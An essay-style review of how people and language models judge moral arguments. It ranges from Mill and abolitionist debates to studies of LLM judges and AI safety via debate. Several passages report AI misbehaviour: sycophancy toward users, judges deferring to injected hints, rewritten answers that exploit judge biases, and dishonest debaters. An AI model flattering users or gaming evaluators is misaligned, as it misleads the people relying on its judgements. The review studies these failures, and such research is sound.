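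John Stuart Mill described both kinds of failure in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which argues for equality between the sexes. People who attack an almost universal opinion, he wrote, "have more difficulty in obtaining a trial" than other litigants have in winning their case. The petitioners to Congress had this problem. If reformers do get a hearing, Mill thought, their audience holds them to a stricter standard, expecting them to answer every possible argument for the other side and to prove a negative.

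In his view, even a complete victory in argument may not help. Refuting an argument may shake an opinion that rests on it, but when an opinion rests on feeling, losing the argument can make people hold it more firmly, because they infer that the feeling must have some deeper ground that the arguments don't reach. They then produce new arguments to replace the old ones.

This describes Hammond fairly well, since he moved from Scripture to history to the price of land. But people with correct opinions do the same. Parents who heard the argument for a public nursery, for example, would keep looking for objections after the first few had failed.

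Mill largely accepts this. He writes that most people can't judge arguments well enough to give up principles they grew up with at the first attack they can't answer. But he complains that they trust custom and general feeling too much. He therefore spends much of the first chapter on where the opinion about women came from, and argues that men's rule began with superior strength and that nobody had tried an alternative. If he is right, the fact that nearly everyone held the opinion was weak evidence for it, because they would have held it whether or not it was true.

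### A dissenting argument that most people still reject

We remember the Lane students and Mill partly because later generations came to agree with them. Anyone who studies only cases like these will conclude that people should listen to dissenters more, and will underestimate how often the majority was right to reject an argument.

Some of the abolitionists also made an argument that hardly anyone accepts today. In September 1838 a peace convention in Boston adopted a declaration by William Lloyd Garrison, the editor of *The Liberator*. It can be set out roughly like this:

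1. It is wrong to use violence against another person, even in self-defence.
2. Every government relies on violence or the threat of it to enforce its laws.
3. It is wrong to appoint someone to do on your behalf what it would be wrong to do yourself.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to hold government office or to vote for anyone who will.

Judged apart from its conclusion, this argument is well made. The conclusion follows with few added assumptions, line 2 is close to a plain fact, and most people accept something like line 3 when they blame a man who hires a murderer. Garrison used the Gospels to defend line 1, as he did to defend his opposition to slavery.

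Most people today would reject line 1, mainly because it forbids the police to stop a killer by force. The judge of 1850 treated line 3 of the antislavery argument in much the same way. McPherson's indicators don't clearly separate the two cases, since most of us rely on the police and have an interest in thinking their actions are permissible. If we are right about the police, then rejecting a premise because of what it implies is sometimes good reasoning, and the judge's mistake was his belief about slavery. But we may be wrong about the police, in which case later historians may describe us as we describe him.

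Hindsight matters less for some criticisms than for others. Hammond confused having a right with exercising a power, and this would be a mistake even if slavery were acceptable. The House told a committee what to conclude before it had read the petitions, which would be unfair whatever the petitions were about. Somebody who shared Hammond's opinion could have made both criticisms at the time. But we have to rely on our own moral views to say that he should have accepted that all men are born equal.

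### Language models trained on old text

In principle, a researcher could ask a language model with the outlook of 1834 to grade the Lane arguments, and repeat the test as often as necessary. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, comes closest to providing such models for a range of periods. It includes text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries and 18 models, each further trained on text from a single century. The models aren't purely historical, because Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing. If one of the models produced a condemnation of slavery, it would be hard to tell whether this came from the writing of nineteenth-century abolitionists or from the modern internet.

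Later projects avoid this by training models from scratch. TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobbyist's project from 2025, uses text published in London between 1800 and 1875. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which was trained only on text written up to 1913. These models are small by current standards and may reason too poorly to be useful judges. Researchers also have to train a model to answer questions, and using modern examples for this can reintroduce modern opinions.

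No published study appears to have used any of these historical models to score arguments from their own period. ProgressGym tests whether methods of training AI can follow and predict changes in human values, which is a different task. A first experiment could run Deans-Browne and Singmann's test on a historical model and a modern one, using reordered sentences about slavery.

The result would describe the opinions of people who got into print. Few enslaved people did, and many of the petitions the House refused to print would be missing from the model's training text.

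## Tests of language models as judges of arguments

Researchers have often had modern language models grade arguments in experiments. They usually choose arguments that people have already scored and check how closely the model's scores match. If the people's scores don't measure quality, a close match doesn't show that the model can judge it.

### What the human labels measure

In 2019 IBM released a collection of 30,497 scored arguments, about five times larger than any earlier one of its kind (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019, *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*). Its 280 contributors wrote short arguments for and against 71 controversial proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. Ten people labelled each argument, marking which side it was on and whether they would recommend that a friend use it, word for word, in a speech on that side. They were told to disregard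 their own opinions.

The labellers agreed closely about which side an argument was on but very little about its quality. Their average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.83 for stance and 0.12 for quality. Gretz and colleagues consider 0.12 acceptable for such a subjective task. They had picked labellers who agreed well with others in earlier tasks, so unselected labellers might have agreed even less.

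To turn ten yes-or-no answers into one score, they gave more weight to labellers who tended to agree with others:

score = total reliability of those who answered yes ÷ total reliability of everyone who answered

A labeller's reliability is their average agreement on quality with other labellers who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. Suppose ten people label the antislavery argument. Eight of them, each with a reliability of 0.15, answer no, and the other two, each with a reliability of 0.05, answer yes. A simple average would give a score of 0.2, but weighting each answer by reliability gives 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.08.

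The weighting reduces the influence of careless labellers, and it seems to help. When the weighted and simple averages ranked two arguments differently, new labellers sided with the weighted average 59% of the time. But weighting, like excluding inconsistent labellers, may also reduce the influence of people with unusual moral views. (Someone who dissents on only one of the 71 topics loses little weight.)

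A model that matches these scores may therefore be matching the crowd's opinions as well as its standards. The labellers may not have managed to disregard their own opinions as instructed, since people in the experiments on everyday arguments favoured their own side when rating quality. Gretz and colleagues seem to have worried about this too, because they tested their formula by comparing only arguments on the same side of a topic, "to avoid annotator bias". But the published scores put both sides on one scale. If most labellers opposed capital punishment, arguments for abolishing it may have higher scores than they deserve, and a model could match the labels better by sharing the preference. This bias would be smaller if the labellers were evenly divided, because their preferences would partly cancel out.

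Other researchers also compare arguments on the same side. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, checks an LLM judge against the judgments of 310 Americans, using only arguments for banning single-use plastics. Neither argument can gain an advantage from its conclusion, but the test can't show whether the judge is harsher on arguments against the ban.

Even experts may not agree about arguments on the same side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates each compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the more persuasive one in each pair. They agreed on 100 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance. The LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did. Because the graduates agreed so little with each other, it is hard to say whether the models were wrong.

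People also disagree about which moral values an argument appeals to. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) give the example of an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One labeller might connect it with equal opportunities, and another with achievement and personal security. Datasets usually keep only the majority's answer, which hides the disagreement. Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict where four labellers would disagree. Their best model scored 0.80 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Researchers could use such a model to decide which arguments need more labels. But all four labellers had a Western background, so the model couldn't learn to flag arguments that Western readers interpret the same way but others interpret differently.

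Sometimes judges notice the same things but give them different weights. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. After two erratic judges were excluded, judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two pieces of advice on home workouts, although all thought the same one was more specific. A small study with seven people found the same pattern. However, LLM judges who disagreed overall agreed only 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate. Of the attributes, factual accuracy is the closest to whether an argument's premises are true, so different weights probably explain only part of the disagreement about arguments.

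### Belief bias in language models

In formal logic, researchers can determine the right answers without polling people. In 2022 Dasgupta, Lampinen and others reported that language models make humanlike errors on syllogisms, and later researchers have mostly agreed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models with four styles of prompt. Most did significantly better when the logically correct answer agreed with common sense. Putting worked examples in the prompt made the models less accurate.

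Researchers have suggested at least two causes. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes research that traced how a model processes a syllogism. The model suppresses the term that the two premises share and carries the remaining terms to the conclusion, but other parts of the network that encode beliefs about the world interfere. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) suggests that training may add to the problem, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer believable conclusions.

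In 2026 SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, set teams the task of building systems that judge validity whatever the content. One of its syllogisms, slightly reworded, is that not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, and therefore all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The organisers measured a "content effect" by averaging two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between believable and unbelievable ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula for the combined score:

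combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The table applies the organisers' definitions to the students in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, to an imaginary judge that calls every argument valid, and to a perfect judge. The differences are in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy | Valid against invalid | Believable against unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
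| Students in 1983 | 68% | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Calls everything valid | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The content effect is a flawed measure of belief bias. The judge in the second row calls everything valid and so ignores the content completely, yet its content effect is slightly larger than the students'. The believability column is a better guide to belief bias.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score of 100 on the main English task, well ahead of the students, although the students judged different arguments. They did this by having a program, rather than the language model, decide whether each argument was valid. Pattern-matching software and a language model first work out the argument's form, meaning whether each line is about all, none or some of a group and where each term appears. The program then looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones,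 but no such table exists for judging newspaper columns.

Models without this kind of help still show bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when someone concludes that a bird flies and then learns that it is a penguin. Models favoured their earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias was much weaker in a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons at length before it answers.

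Strong models are nevertheless very accurate on many questions with known answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better answer about 96% of the time. Current models are therefore probably much better at formal logic than the students were, though many still err in the same direction. A proper comparison would give people and current models the same political syllogisms, but no study seems to have done this.

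To find biases such as fallacy oversight, in which a judge looks only at the final answer, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe an automatic search:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for long answers.
2. The judge compares each rewritten answer with the right one and explains its choice.
3. The teacher looks for new biases in the explanations of the judge's mistakes.
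4. The program keeps a new bias if exploiting it makes the judge err more often on a separate test.

Across seven fairly small models, exploiting these biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in mathematics. On a harder test that Lai and colleagues built in this way, four of five stronger models did no better than guessing. The last step needs questions with known right answers, so the program couldn't be used to confirm that a judge overlooks gaps in moral arguments whose conclusions it accepts.

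### The shortage of matched moral arguments

The most direct test would give a judge matched pairs of arguments on moral issues and compare the marks given to each side. Very few experiments come close to this. The nearest, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), uses questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer. One is whether a patient should undergo a procedure that will paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. For each question, a model wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy of the model checked that neither answer conceded the point. A third copy scored the answers from 0 to 10 or compared them directly, with ties allowed. The researchers alternated the order of the two sides.

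When asked the questions directly, the five models mostly said that both sides were debatable, but they were much more likely to favour a side when acting as judges. This could be bias, or the judges could have been rightly rewarding better arguments, because the arguments weren't properly matched and a model may argue better for the side it prefers. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges did respond to reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and hardly took sides, whereas a judge that rewarded only the conclusion should have preferred one of them.

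Deans-Browne and Singmann's reordered sentences would avoid this problem, and it would be cheap to give them to a model.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison on a different task. Claude Opus 4.5 read pairs of responses about international conflicts and scored how unequally they treated the countries. Hiding the countries' names barely changed the scores, and a judge model from another company produced similar rankings. These results are encouraging, but a model may still recognise a country from other details, and spotting unequal treatment is different from judging an argument's quality.

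Judges with different politics may still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three LLM judges, chosen from the left, right and centre of the models it tested. The three agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers checked them by having them score a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and one meant to be balanced. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, and all three judges placed the balanced text somewhat to the left. The text may really have been a little left-wing. If it wasn't, the judges shared a bias that comparing them with one another would not have revealed.

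### Opinions and hints in the prompt

Models that judge arguments can also adopt the opinion of the person asking for the mark. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites earlier research by Sharma and others in which models' feedback on writing was strongly biased towards any judgement the prompt expressed. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. If a student writes "I think this essay on abortion is terrible" before asking for a mark, the mark may be a poor guide to the essay's quality.

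*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies how models respond to users who state their identity and opinions. A panel of LLM judges checks the responses for bias, with sensible instructions to evaluate the response rather than the user's opinion. The judges flag a response as biased if it treats one position as the only defensible one, or if it makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. These rules suit the contested dilemmas in the study, but judges following them would also flag an answer that simply said slavery was wrong.

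*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether judges resist a hint when they can check the facts. Four LLM judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database, and they could run code and inspect the results. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without the hint. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still failed the agent. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

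In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, stated the correct conclusion in their own words, and then deferred to the expert. Hints had more effect when they were worded confidently and came from a specialist. Both judges also reversed themselves more often when they had investigated longer, though they may have investigated longer because those cases were harder.

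Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It looks more like deference to authority, because the opinion came from outside and contradicted the judge's own. A prevailing consensus could have the same effect on how moral arguments are judged. The judge might give an argument a lower mark if a note said that experts in ethics had already found it weak, and it would have no database to check the note against. Such a note could be mistaken, since it would have been easy in 1850 to find a professor who would call the antislavery argument weak.

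### How far arguments move a model

A fair judge has to be open to arguments against its own view. Triedman and Shmatikov measured this openness in nine models by asking them neutrally worded questions about 107 controversial issues. They asked each question with no arguments, with equal numbers of arguments on both sides, with three on one side and one on the other, and with arguments on one side only. The arguments were written by people and came from ProCon, a website about public controversies.

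The models changed their answers on many issues. But with no arguments to read, they gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. Every model that took the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its answers. A few models shifted away from the side the arguments supported. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12.2% more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it declined far less often when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones.

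On one issue, whether AI is beneficial or harmful for society, all the models always answered that it is beneficial before reading any arguments. Anyone who asked a second model to judge an argument that AI is harmful would therefore have got a judge that started on the same side as the first.

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found similar shifts with 62 political statements, which four models rated from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Mistral's average was −0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with a supporting one and −0.58 with an opposing one. Llama 3.2, oddly, agreed more after reading opposing arguments, with its average rising from −0.31 to 0.07. Kaur also used the IBM arguments and found that an argument's strength affected how often the models moved towards it. She interprets the shifts as partly sycophantic. Some of them may be, but an open-minded reader would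 also change their mind after reading a good argument.

The difficulty is to tell whether a model is responding to reasons or drifting towards what it already thought. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. In standard Bayesian reasoning, people can't predict which way their own opinion will move. If they expected to become more confident after thinking about a question, they should already be more confident. So across many questions, a model's starting belief should not predict how its belief then changes. He and colleagues fit this line:

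change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It is zero for a reasoner whose belief changes are unpredictable, and positive for one that tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Its changes are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so *M* is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33.

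He and colleagues tried the test on forecasts, on decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, and on moral and political questions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. They found positive scores across many models and prompts. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, so the measure seems to detect a real fault, but there is no such check for the moral questions.

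I can see two innocent explanations for a positive score. A separate model infers each belief from the text, so a model that opens cautiously and ends firmly may seem to entrench its view when only its style has changed. The deeper explanation comes from Dorst's argument about the word puzzle. If, as he argues, looking for flaws and finding none is ambiguous evidence, a reasonable person's opinion can move in a predictable direction. The link between the score and inaccurate forecasts counts against both explanations, at least for forecasting.

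He and colleagues also found that models entrenched their beliefs more when they reasoned step by step, whereas in *DERELAB* extended reasoning reduced bias, possibly because *DERELAB* gives models rules from which they can work out the answer. On an open question, longer reasoning also lets a model produce more arguments for the view it already favors.

### Using one model to certify another

Researchers increasingly use one model to check how well another reasons about morality. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, compare this to having students mark each other's homework. To trust a judge's verdict on whether another model noticed the morally relevant facts of a case, we must already know that the judge notices them, which is the ability we wanted to test. This is even more circular when a model learns from its own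 verdicts on its own moral arguments, as in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' work.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the judge. It re-examines *MoReBench*, in which models' answers to moral dilemmas covered only about 60% to 75% of the points in the experts' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because the experts had listed every relevant consideration while the models had written an ordinary answer. So they asked the models to write rubrics too, and an LLM judge checked how many of the experts' points the models' rubrics included.

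| Model | Experts' points covered by its rubric | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know much more about morality than their ordinary answers show, and that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. They may be right, but it is suspicious that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of general points about harm, consent and the people affected might match most rubrics, especially if the judge is lenient. The scores for ordinary answers separate strong models from weak ones much better.

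Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and those that appeared only in the experts'. The models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many. GPT-5.4 was the judge for part of this count, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44, compared with 2.88 for the runner-up. A consideration counted only if a separate measure of textual similarity agreed with the judge, which limits any bias towards GPT-5.4's own rubrics but may not remove it.

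Their most persuasive result is that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s instruction to write general criteria. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' scores for the same answers by an average of 18.4 percentage points, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from how the experts had worded the rubrics.

Kilov, Lazar and colleagues avoid circularity by testing models without asking anyone whether an answer is good. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked for the morally relevant features of each. They then added material that should make no moral difference, such as an unrelated emotional story, trivial details or an old chat, and asked again. A program compared the meaning of the two lists. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed similar enough to pass a threshold set in advance.

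This seems to conflict with a study by Shaw and others, in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Both results could be right, since a model may list the same features each time but weigh them differently after reading something sad.

The test still needs someone to decide which details are morally irrelevant. GPT-5.4 wrote the added details, and two experts who checked a sample almost always agreed with it. More importantly, a model can pass the test while being consistently wrong. One that shared the outlook of the judge of 1850 might leave an enslaved woman's wishes off its list every time. Kilov and colleagues therefore rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the plain cases, but those comparisons can't expose a blind spot that models and people share.

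### Consistent judges that measure the wrong thing

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 models, partly to see whether consistent judges are also good ones. Two of the most consistent, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had serious position bias, meaning they favoured an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Qwen chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, although the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. The researchers could detect this bias because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality. A judge could favour one side of the abortion debate just as consistently, and swapping the order of the arguments would not reveal it.

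Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that consistency isn't enough to make a judge good, since a thermometer stuck at one temperature is perfectly consistent. A good judge should change its verdict when, and only when, an edit to the text makes a relevant difference. They call such a judge "valid" in the sense that it measures what it should, which is unrelated to logical validity. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim stronger, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins.

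The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more confident. A judge of moral arguments with the same weakness might miss a change from "slavery usually harms children" to "slavery always harms children".

A judge can agree with human labels fairly often without understanding what it reads, so comparing its verdicts with those labels often fails to reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features of the text, such as length. On five public datasets, these predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the human labels, while guessing would match about half.

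Researchers could apply the same test to moral arguments. If they deleted line 3 from the antislavery argument, its conclusion would no longer follow, and a good judge should lower the mark. They could delete the corresponding line from a proslavery argument and check that the judge lowered its mark by the same amount. This would work even if every judge agreed about slavery, because whether an argument has a gap is a matter of logic. It would be harder to test whether a judge recognises a reasonable moral premise. Chen and colleagues rely on human annotators to decide whether an edit should change the verdict, and require at least 75% of them to agree. In 1850, researchers could easily have found annotators who agreed that replacing line 3 with something less extreme would improve the antislavery argument.

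## Debates and tournaments as a way to compare moral arguments

Unlike those annotators, an abolitionist would have had a reason to defend line 3. The judge of 1850 also needed to hear someone argue against the proslavery argument about guaranteed food and shelter. An abolitionist trying to win would have looked for the counterexample the judge missed, a life sentence with hard labour, and the judge could then have seen for himself that it worked.

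A debate can make up for selective scrutiny because the judge no longer has to find the flaws. But he still has to decide whether each objection is any good, and he will rely on his own moral views to do so.

### Training AI systems to debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debates to train AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly. In the simplest version:

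1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each attacks the other's last point rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and they stop when one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

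The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, debaters who want to win should tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the assumption holds, but they give mathematical cases in which it does. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which the judge can't count, and how many there are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which half. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check is prime or not.

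In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, and the researchers note that debate fails if debaters can lie about evidence the judge never sees.

A debate about slavery ends in claims that are harder to check than a pixel or a prime number. Suppose the abolitionist states line 3 and a planter replies that Scripture permits slavery. The abolitionist asks whether anyone may sell a white farmhand's children. The judge is sure that nobody may, so the abolitionist wins if the planter can't explain the difference. But the planter might win by steering the debate to a mistaken belief that the judge holds just as firmly, such as that the law must never take a man's property. Whether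 the true side is easier to defend depends on what else the judge believes.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, so that they can count how often the judge is right. Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, but its own human debates did improve it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the suggested reasons for the difference: the debates were longer, the judges could ask questions, and the judges could not read the story.

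*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that debate between models did not significantly outperform asking a weak model the question unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can only guess which step is false.

None of the work above tested judges with strong opinions of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. They judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side, and judged the claim again. The table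 gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after.

| Judges | Two debaters | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that figure compares debate with the single adviser, and about half of it comes from the harm the adviser did. When the adviser argued for a false answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

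The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views can't have misled them much about these particular claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) devised a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, so that a false general belief would lead people to believe the false statement. For instance, somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research into them. About half of the 507 human judges across the experiments started with a false general belief.

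In the basic debate experiment, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement before reading the debate, fewer than if they had guessed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference. Small groups did better when Carro and colleagues counted their votes, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, but discussing the debate afterwards added nothing.

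LLM judges benefited less reliably. Carro and colleagues chose judge models weaker than the debaters. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The researchers also told models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was told to hold the true belief, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was told to hold the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. A model may treat such an instruction as a role to play, so these results may not apply to beliefs it acquired in training.

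The results from panels of LLM judges are more relevant when there is a prevailing consensus. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. Discussion seems to help a panel only if its members differ, and when there is a consensus, it is hard to find members who differ on the point that matters.

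### Debates on questions without a known answer

Researchers can't measure how accurately judges decide whether abortion is wrong without first deciding that themselves. In debates on such questions, they can measure which side persuades the judge, but that side may not have the better argument.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions. The researchers recorded each model's opinion, described a judge who disagreed with it, and let the model choose a side. Models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they defended their stated opinions, but in direct comparisons their arguments against those opinions were rated higher in quality. If the more persuasive argument can be the lower-quality one, the winner of a debate may not have argued better. Letting debaters choose sides also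 means that both may defend the view the judge already holds, so a judge who supported slavery in 1850 could have heard no argument against it.

Models can also debate until they agree, but the more stubborn one may then win. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates between pairs of models about who was at fault in everyday moral dilemmas. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of the debates and its opponent did so in 0.6%. Nearly all the movement was therefore towards the opponent's verdict, though the opponent may not have had better reasons.

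### A tournament in which a model judges its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to do without known answers by rewarding a model for arguing well, in the hope that it would then judge better too. They took their training material from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, in which Jean Valjean must choose between letting an innocent man go to prison in his place and abandoning the people who depend on him. The procedure was as follows:

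1. A large model extracted 185 possible dilemmas and wrote each one as a logical formula with a situation and two duties.
2. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas without an easy compromise.
3. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism.
4. The same model compared every pair of answers written from the same viewpoint, once in each order, and chose the better argument. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
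5. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners.

Eight answers make 28 pairs and therefore 56 comparisons. To turn the results into rewards, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues estimated a strength for each answer. If two answers have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

chance that the first wins = *a* ÷ (*a* + *ν* × *b*)

The number *ν* is greater than 1 to allow for ties. If *ν* were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Training then compared the logarithm of each answer's strength, minus a length penalty, with the average for the other seven.

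Before training, they checked the model's judgement against human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments from the IBM collection. On a third of the pairs, the model called a tie or changed its choice when the arguments were swapped. On the rest, it chose the argument that people preferred 78.5% of the time. This agreement was 93.3% when people's preference was strong, but only 55.0% when they were nearly indifferent. A model several times larger agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4%), though it was much more consistent.

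They then tested the trained model on moral questions that it hadn't seen in training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
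| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, and the order of the options affected its verdicts less than half as often. But its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points, give or take about 1.6, and it remained almost as sycophantic. When two quarrelling flatmates each ask for advice, a sycophantic model tells both that they are right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that "consistency is not validity". They use "validity" for judgements that withstand the user's premises and match the accepted moral, not for logical validity.

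Training changed the model's style a good deal. It used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less, whichever ethical viewpoint it was arguing from. Words like "must" were also linked more strongly to a high reward than any other feature the researchers measured. But the model's overall preferences followed its ratings for dialectic most closely, then logic, and rhetoric least. Those ratings came from the same model, however, and no person assessed the arguments it wrote during training.

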